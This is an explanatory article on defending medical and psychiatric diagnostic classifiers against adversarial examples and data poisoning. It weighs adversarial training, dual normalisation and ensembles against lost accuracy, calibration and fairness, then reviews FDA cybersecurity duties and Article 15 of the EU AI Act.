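Ignoring faint signs can also have benefits. In Mouton and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points across five tasks, but raised accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images in four of them. On retinal scans, accuracy on degraded images rose from 28% to 61%. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks kept 57% to 74% accuracy, while the accuracy of ordinary networks fell to almost zero. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the team did not try the simpler remedy of training on degraded images. The team suggests asking clinicians which kind of model they would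 prefer.

### Separate normalisation for clean and altered scans

Han and colleagues found a way to recover the lost accuracy. Their network, like many deep networks, uses batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each internal signal and divides by its standard deviation. Altered images produce different internal signals from clean ones, so a single set of statistics fits neither well.

For example, a signal might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean scans, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on altered ones. An equal mix of the two has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. A clean scan with a value of 3 is above average for clean scans, but normalising it with the mixed statistics gives about −0.2, slightly below average.

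The solution, dual batch normalisation, is to keep two sets of normalisation parameters, γ for clean images and γ′ for altered ones, while sharing all the other parameters θ. Training then minimises

E[ L(θ, γ, x, y) + maximum over δ in S of L(θ, γ′, x + δ, y) ]

With this change, the team found no significant difference in AUC, sensitivity or specificity between the adversarially trained network and an ordinary one on any of the three datasets. But the tests could have missed real differences. The X-ray test set contained only 202 scans, and the team counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. If 60 of those scans showed a particular condition, a five-point fall in sensitivity would mean three more missed patients, too few for the test to detect.

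A second test on 22,433 X-rays from another institution is more convincing. The network with dual normalisation nearly matched the ordinary one, but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

The more serious problem is that a hospital has to choose one set of parameters for each scan. Always using γ gives good accuracy on clean scans but little of the protection, while always using γ′ gives the protection but lowers clean accuracy. To choose correctly, the hospital would have to know which scans someone had altered, in which case it could simply reject them. Dual normalisation therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, though it may still be worthwhile for its effect on explanations.

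### How doctors rated the explanations

A saliency map colours each pixel according to how strongly a small change to it would affect the model's loss or output. Six radiologists rated Han and colleagues' maps for 100 images from each dataset. A score of 0 meant that the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease, and 5 meant that they pointed to it clearly. The average ratings were as follows:

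| Training | X-ray | Knee MRI | Lung CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Adversarial, one normalisation | 2.20 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| Adversarial, dual normalisation | 2.69 | 2.17 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but even the best maps were mediocre. On the radiologists' scale, 2 meant a doubtful connection with the disease and 3 meant a definite but partial one. Adding random noise to the training images helped less than adversarial training. In a separate test with one radiologist, maps from networks trained with noise scored 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

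Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, compared saliency maps with marks made by orthopaedic surgeons on 69 X-rays of broken bones. They used five networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on everyday photographs, plus one ordinary network, and retrained only the last layer of each to detect fractures. With one method of drawing the maps, the most strongly highlighted 15% of each image contained 57% of the surgeons' marks for the most robust network and 11% for the ordinary one. Highlighting pixels at random would be expected to capture 15%.

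The robust networks were also more accurate on unaltered X-rays, at 98% to 99% compared with 93% for the ordinary network. But the ordinary network had an older design than some of the others, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. The fourth most robust network also matched the surgeons' marks better than the second most robust. The test set contained many rotated or duplicate images, so the accuracy figures come from far fewer patients than its 506 X-rays suggest. About 250 of the X-rays showed fractures, but only 69 of those were unique.

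A map that highlights the right area doesn't prove that the model reasons like a doctor. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes this objection for everyday photographs. Such maps are also harder to check in psychiatry, because psychiatrists can't mark depression on an EEG or a connectome the way a surgeon can mark a fracture. Doctors could more easily rate explanations of a text or speech classifier, since they know which statements and ways of speaking are worrying.

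### Retraining against one pattern for every X-ray

Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, attacked COVID-Net, a public model that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They used a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image, so the attacker doesn't need a new calculation for each patient. This was a white-box attack because calculating the pattern required the model and its training images.

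The pattern changed no pixel by more than about 5 of 256 shades. With it, the smaller version of COVID-Net misclassified 87.4% of the test images, nearly always as COVID-19. A random pattern of the same size caused errors on only 13.4%.

The team then retrained the model in five rounds. In each round they calculated ten universal patterns against the current model, added them to half of the training images, and trained for a little longer. Finally, they tested the retrained model with a new pattern calculated against it, which it had not seen in training. The error rate under attack had fallen to 22.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 90%.

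Of the 231 test images, 51 (22.1%) were still misclassified, and 45 of these errors were among the 100 images of other pneumonia. A patient with bacterial pneumonia would have had about a 55% chance of a correct answer under attack. Only 31 of the test images showed COVID-19, so the good result for that group could easily change with more patients.

Hirano and colleagues did not test the retrained model against perturbations calculated for individual images, which are usually more powerful. Their result applies to an attacker who wants one reusable pattern, perhaps for malicious software in an X-ray machine, but it is little evidence of how the model would hold up against someone who can work on a single patient's file.

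### An ensemble with different weaknesses

Another approach is to let several networks vote and make sure that they don't all rely on the same features. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tested this on heart recordings against ordinary PGD and the smoothed attack that doctors had found hard to spot. The attacks were white-box and targeted all the networks together.

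They used two methods to make the networks differ. Decorrelation adds a penalty during training if a linear formula can predict one network's internal features from another's. Fourier partitioning gives each network a different range of frequencies, so one might depend on slow waves and another on sharp peaks. Neither method requires adversarial examples, and decorrelation added between about 10 minutes and almost six hours of training per network.

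The table compares these methods with adversarial training on two datasets. One contains recordings from a single pair of electrodes, sorted into four classes, and the other contains standard 12-lead recordings, sorted into nine. The PGD columns show results under a medium-strength attack for each dataset.

| Ensemble | Single-lead, clean | Single-lead, PGD | 12-lead, clean | 12-lead, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
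| Ordinary | 83.8% | 2.8% | 80.3% | 13.5% |
| Decorrelation and partitioning | 85.6% | 5.6% | 80.3% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 53.3% | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Adversarial training and decorrelation | 80.1% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 34.0% |

Adversarial training cost almost nothing on the simpler recordings but 22 points on the 12-lead ones. Wiedeman and Wang think that their networks were too small to learn both the diagnosis and the resistance from so many more measurements. (Their results for the adversarially trained ensemble on 12-lead data are identical for both attacks at every strength, so one set may be a mistake.)

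Decorrelation and partitioning preserved accuracy on clean recordings but gave hardly any correct answers under attack. Their advantage is in recognising doubtful cases. When the networks disagree, the ensemble can mark the recording as uncertain and pass it to a doctor. On single-lead recordings under the attack in the table, this ensemble marked an average of 68% of its wrong answers as uncertain across all possible thresholds, compared with 23% for the adversarially trained ensemble.

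The two defences differ less in how often they gave a wrong answer without a warning than in accuracy. The diverse ensemble did so for about 30% of attacked recordings (0.944 × 0.32), and the adversarially trained one for about 36% (0.467 × 0.77). A clinic with enough doctors to review uncertain cases might prefer the diverse ensemble, because it would lose no accuracy when nobody was attacking. An app with no staff would gain little from it. Wiedeman and Wang simulated such a referral system, but assumed that doctors would classify every referred recording correctly.

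### Fifty more missed cases

Accuracy is easier to weigh against a possible attack when it is expressed in patients rather than percentages. If a clinic screens 10,000 people for depression and 1,000 of them have it, a model with a sensitivity of 85% misses 150 of those patients. If adversarial training lowers the sensitivity to 80%, the model misses 200.

The defence has to prevent at least that much harm. Let n be the number of attacks per 10,000 people that would fool the ordinary model, s the share of them that the defence stops, and H the harm done by one successful attack, measured in missed cases. The defence is worthwhile if

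n × s × H > 50

Suppose adversarial training stops 60% of attacks and one person in 10,000 attacks the model. For the training to be worthwhile, a successful attack must do at least as much harm as 83 missed cases. If the clinic values a missed case at $10,000, the attack would have to cost more than $830,000. Few individual frauds are that large, but a pilot who hides suicidal thoughts could do far more harm.

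If the attacker is a depressed person who wants to look well, the attack produces one more missed case, so H is 1. The defence would then be worthwhile only if there were at least 84 such attacks per 10,000 people, so more than 8% of the depressed people screened would have to be attacking the test. The two kinds of missed case also differ morally, because the attacker chose to avoid detection, while many of the other 50 people might have wanted help.

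The clinic could lower the threshold for a positive result until sensitivity returned to 85%, but that would cause more false alarms. If specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears, fell from 90% to 86%, another 360 of the 9,000 healthy people would get an unnecessary follow-up interview. A defence that raised clean accuracy, as ABAT did for people already in its EEG training data, would avoid this choice, but nobody has shown such a gain for new psychiatric patients.

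### Effects on calibration

Many screening services use the model's probability to decide whom to contact first, so its accuracy matters. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% risk turn out to have the condition. An attack can distort the probability without changing the diagnosis. A defence can also distort it, even when there is no attack.

*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of illness and y is 1 for ill people and 0 for healthy ones. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.9 adds only 0.01 if the person is ill but 0.81 if the person is healthy, so confident mistakes count heavily. The score depends on both calibration and accuracy, so a change in the score doesn't show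 which of them has changed.

They tested chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, both as recorded and with the contrast altered as another machine might alter it. Ordinary adversarial training left the X-ray and ultrasound models sensitive to the change in contrast. This seems to contradict Mouton and colleagues' results on degraded images, but those were averages over many kinds of damage. Changing the contrast also alters many pixels by far more than a small perturbation budget allows.

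Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' own method trains the model on altered images and on images with changed contrast, and penalises it for giving them different probabilities. It kept clean accuracy on X-rays and mammograms and improved the Brier score after the contrast change, but lost some clean accuracy on ultrasound. The ultrasound images were 3,119 frames from 195 videos. If frames from the same video were in both the training and test data, all of the ultrasound results are too optimistic.

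Evidence on calibration from everyday photographs is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 study with the same title as the EEG study mentioned earlier, reproduced a known result in a small group of similar networks, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.09 for adversarially trained models and 0.27 for ordinary ones. Across a broad range of designs, though, adversarial training made calibration worse, so a hospital has to measure the effect on its own model.

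In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) present a method that calculates, for each range of confidence, how wrong a trained model's probabilities could become if an attacker changed the image by no more than a given Euclidean distance. They tested it on 11 medical imaging tasks. A clinic could use a similar calculation for a depression model to check whether a reported risk of 20% might really be 60%.

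### Who bears the loss

A small drop in average sensitivity can hide a large drop for a small group. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 depressed people in the screening example belong to one minority. If sensitivity fell by 25 points for them and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would fall by only five points, but all 50 additional missed cases would be in that minority.

In medical studies, the effects of adversarial training have varied between diseases. Only 2.4% of the images in Han and colleagues' X-ray data showed pneumonia, and the adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable at detecting it than the ordinary network, which they suspect was because there were too few examples. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because in Hirano and colleagues' retrained model the common type of pneumonia did worst, while COVID-19, with only 152 training images, did well.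 *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) treats this unevenness as a general weakness of adversarial training and gives the worst-affected classes more weight during training.

Researchers have given less attention to differences between groups of people. In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) studied Parkinson's disease in 1,084 people, using models they had already adjusted to treat groups more equally. Poisoned training data and leaked labels lowered one model's accuracy by 20% and widened the gaps between age, sex and racial groups. They showed that an attack can harm some groups more than others, but did not test whether adversarial training would protect those groups.

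*CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin diagnosis across skin tones, gives another reason to test models separately for each purpose. The model with the best clean accuracy, 84.8%, fell to 8.5% under a weak FGSM attack. The most resistant model kept 27.2%, although its clean accuracy was lower.

For depression, a fair test would compare sensitivity before and after adversarial training by age, sex, ethnicity, language and medication. The public datasets are too small for this. One DAIC-WOZ test set includes only 14 depressed people, so a subgroup might have two or three.

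### The missing clinical trial

No prospective trial appears to have tested an adversarially trained diagnostic model, in psychiatry or elsewhere in medicine. Such a trial would fix the model before following new patients, whereas all the studies above used stored data. No one seems to have asked psychiatrists to judge an adversarially trained model's answers or explanations either.

Even basic checks are uncommon in medical imaging. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies, fewer than 6% of which tested their model on external data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found no study in its sample that reported performance under added noise, lower resolution or a change of data source. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tested compact networks under FGSM and PGD, but lists adaptive attacks, demographic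 differences and prospective evaluation among its omissions.

In a fairly simple first psychiatric trial, a clinic could run an ordinary depression model and an adversarially trained one on the same new patients, without showing staff the results, and compare both with later clinical interviews. Suppose the true sensitivities were 85% and 80%, and the models disagreed on 10% of the depressed patients. The trial would need about 310 depressed patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so it would have to enrol roughly 3,100 people if 10% of them were depressed. The researchers could then measure robust accuracy on the same patients by attacking copies of their recordings, which wouldn't put anyone's care at risk.

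## Security requirements for medical AI in the United States and the European Union

US and EU law both require makers of medical devices to address security in general, and EU law also mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples. Neither requires adversarial training for psychiatric classifiers or sets a minimum accuracy under attack. How much a maker must show depends first on whether the classifier counts as a medical device.

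### Medical devices, wellness apps and platform tools

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) applies this test to psychiatry, covering products intended to "diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition". Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device. The FDA also chooses not to regulate low-risk functions that may meet the definition, a policy called enforcement discretion.

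The same model can be a medical device in one app and not in another, depending on what the app claims to do. An app that shows a "depression score" claims to detect a disorder, while one that shows "vocal energy" and suggests a walk does not. The FDA does not regulate most AI mental-health tools now available, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*.

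Speakers at the FDA's advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2025 disagreed about this distinction. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, called it flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot, thought existing rules already dealt with the main risks of such products. Zuckerman's point applies to security too, because a manipulated answer from a wellness app can do as much harm as a manipulated diagnosis if people trust both equally.

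Two speakers from MIT wanted manufacturers to provide interfaces through which outside researchers and patients could test their models. These interfaces would make independent attack tests much easier. They would also help black-box attackers, so manufacturers would have to control who used them and how often.

The FDA has already authorised aids for diagnosing autism and assessing ADHD. At the meeting, the head of the company Kintsugi said it was preparing an application for software that screens for depression and anxiety from the voice. It planned to use the De Novo route, which is for types of device with no equivalent on the market.

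The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by then, but none used generative AI for mental health. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but stressed that the paper was not guidance and set no expectations. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A company that wants to sell a large language model as a depression test therefore has to rely on the general rules for devices.

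### Cybersecurity duties under US law

The main US security law for medical devices is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts a device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the maker never meant it to go online. A phone app that scores speech would almost certainly be a cyber device, and so would most EEG headsets.

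The maker of a cyber device has three main duties:

- **Monitoring.** It must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them.
- **Secure development.** It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. It must also issue regular updates, and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities.
- **A list of components.** It must provide a software bill of materials, which names the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device.

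These duties are binding, but most of the FDA's more detailed advice is not. The agency's guidance uses "should" to mean recommended, not required. Still, a company that ignores the advice may have trouble getting its product authorised. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks encryption against a newly discovered threat. If the company couldn't show that the alarms were still safe, the agency would probably refuse to treat the software as equivalent to an existing product.

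The duty to issue updates suits ordinary software flaws better than weaknesses in a trained model. A small patch can fix a flaw in Bluetooth code, but a model that fails under a PGD attack needs retraining, which may lower its accuracy on real patients and still leave it vulnerable.

Retraining also raises a problem with how companies report changes. The FDA asks for less security documentation when a change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is an algorithm change that leaves the software's architecture, structure and connections unchanged. A company that retrained its depression model on new recordings might put the update in this category, although an attacker would try to poison new training data. However, the agency says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change.

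### The FDA's advice on poisoning and evasion

The FDA addresses attacks on models more directly in its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025. The agency at first gave the final version low priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

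The draft already seems to affect how the FDA reviews products. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Hogan Lovells is a law firm that advises companies making such devices, so it sees these questions first-hand but also has a commercial reason to emphasise them. The firm also says the FDA has recognised a technical report on the security of machine-learning devices, AAMI CR515:2025.

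Data poisoning and model evasion are both on the draft's list of risks. Backdoors come under "model bias", as a way to trigger biased behaviour later. ("Data leakage" in the draft means the theft of data, not an overlap between training and test data.)

The FDA asks for at least two kinds of security test. In fuzz testing, a program feeds the device malformed inputs, such as an EEG file with a missing channel, to see whether it crashes. In penetration testing, people try to break into the device. A classifier can pass a fuzz test and still be easy to fool, because random changes to an input cause far fewer errors than calculated ones.

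A penetration test could include PGD or an adaptive attack, but the FDA doesn't specify either in its advice on AI. It does ask manufacturers to report each test's scope, duration and methods, and the testers' independence and expertise. A reviewer could therefore notice if nobody had attacked the model itself, and ask why.

The draft also suggests defences that a manufacturer might consider:

| Threat | Suggested defences |
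|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Checking and cleaning data, detecting anomalies, cryptographic hashes, adversarial training |
| Forged data that causes overfitting or bias | Differential privacy, secure multi-party computation, authenticating data, watermarking, continuous monitoring |
| Model evasion | Adversarial training, strict checks on inputs |

Some of these suggestions address the threat better than others. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals only changes made after it was calculated, so, like provenance tracking, it can't expose a researcher who altered the scans beforehand. Watermarking can prove who owns a model, but it doesn't keep forged data out. Secure multi-party computation lets hospitals train a model together without showing one another their data, so, like cryptographic aggregation, it can hide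 a poisoned contribution.

The FDA's most surprising suggestion is adversarial training against data poisoning, since the usual kind of adversarial training defends against evasion. A manufacturer could follow this suggestion and be no safer from poisoning.

The FDA warns that adversarial training against evasion may reduce accuracy, and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage the trade-off. In the earlier screening example, the company would have to explain why better protection justified missing 50 more cases of depression. The request is sensible, but the draft doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, so two companies could both report 80% robust accuracy after very different tests.

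The draft's general advice on testing may help psychiatric classifiers more than its advice on security. The FDA asks manufacturers to test on data independent of the training data and to explain publicly how they kept the two separate. Many of the speech and EEG studies tested models on people already in the training data, so they would have trouble meeting this standard for a diagnostic device. The agency also asks for results by sex, age, race and ethnicity. Devices that resemble questionnaires may need evidence that they measure what they are meant to, which is hard to show for any test of depression.

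The FDA also encourages manufacturers to monitor performance after sale. Such monitoring could reveal a poisoned update that harms many patients, but probably not one person's evasion attack. If a clinic screens 1,000 people with depression and one of them evades detection this way, measured sensitivity falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data ("data poisoning"), pre-trained components ("model poisoning") and the model's inputs ("adversarial examples"). The article doesn't specify which defence to use or how well the defence must work.

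The Act also requires instructions for use that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the maker has tested the system. A hospital could use these levels to compare two products, but only if both makers described the attacks they used in testing in enough detail.

The EU's AI Act treats any AI medical device as high-risk if the EU's medical device regulation requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. A psychiatric classifier usually needs this assessment because software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally belongs to class IIa or higher. The maker can cover both laws in one set of documents, and the notified body checks compliance with both together.

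The EU has postponed these requirements. National Law Review reports that the amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the deadline for AI in medical devices and other regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

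Some products will have longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the AI Act, such systems generally have to comply only once their makers change the design significantly. A depression test that went on sale in 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 15 for years. The medical device regulation applies in the meantime and requires makers to consider information security, but it doesn't mention adversarial examples.

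### A speech test, a wellness app and a platform

Suppose a company sells an FDA-authorised device that scores depression from speech. A second company puts the same model in a wellness app that talks only about mood and relaxation. A social-media platform uses a text model to scan posts for suicide risk and shows a helpline number to people it flags. Their main duties would be roughly as follows:

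| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Speech test | FDA authorisation and the duties of section 524B; advice to test security and consider adversarial training | Medical device rules now; Article 15 from 2 August 2028 |
| Wellness app | Probably no FDA review; consumer law forbids deceptive claims | Possibly Article 15 from 2 December 2027 |
| Platform | Probably no FDA review | Usually no duty under Article 15; very large platforms must assess risks to users' well-being |

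The wellness app's regulatory status in the United States depends on its maker's claims. If the app started displaying the model's depression score, it would probably need FDA authorisation, even if its advertising still called it a wellness product.

The app's position is less clear in the EU. The AI Act lists emotion recognition among its stand-alone high-risk uses and defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the voice. Depression is a disorder rather than an emotion, but an app that reports sadness or stress might well qualify. If it did, Article 15 would apply to the wellness app eight months before it applied to the medical device with the same model.

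The platform's scan uses written posts, which aren't normally biometric data, so it would not count as emotion recognition. It could still be high-risk if an ambulance service used its scores to decide whom to reach first, because the Act lists emergency dispatch as a separate high-risk category. Otherwise, the most relevant EU law is the Digital Services Act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess serious risks to mental well-being and consider how deliberate manipulation of their service affects those risks. A platform could include attempts to evade its suicide-risk model in that assessment, but the law doesn't require it to test the model with adversarial examples.

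These duties depend on the product's purpose and its maker's claims, not on how easy the model is to attack. Nobody supervises the people who write posts or record themselves at home, so the platform and the wellness app could both be easier to attack than a speech test in a clinic, yet they face lighter legal requirements. This may be reasonable where a wrong answer only leads to an unnecessary relaxation exercise, but it is harder to defend for the platform, where a missed warning could lead to a death.

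### The difficulty of setting a required level

Technical standards don't provide a figure either. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the US standards institute is voluntary. Besides adversarial training, they identify two defences against evasion that have held up comparatively well. One is randomised smoothing, in which the model classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. The other is formal verification, a mathematical proof that no change within a given budget can alter the model's answer. All three reduce accuracy, increase computing time or do both, and Vassilev and colleagues consider none of them a complete solution.

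A regulator that wanted to set a minimum standard for robustness would need a different limit for each kind of data on how much an attack may change the input. It could express the limit for speech in decibels, but for text it would have to count changed words and ask clinicians whether the meaning had stayed the same. It would also have to specify the attack, since companies could otherwise test against a weak one.

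Even a modest requirement might exclude every current product. If speech classifiers had to be 75% accurate under PGD, with a perturbation 60 decibels quieter than the voice, neither of Amiri and Kodrasi's Parkinson's detectors would have passed. Adversarial training of the smaller one would not have changed that. If companies met the rule by accepting many more missed diagnoses, patients could be worse off than with no rule.

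Requiring companies to report the results of a standard test would be easier than requiring them to pass one, because regulators would not have to decide in advance what the result should be. The FDA already asks companies how they manage the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and the AI Act will require them to state the level of robustness they have tested. The FDA or EU regulators could ask companies to report clean and robust accuracy on the same new patients and to name the attack and its budget.
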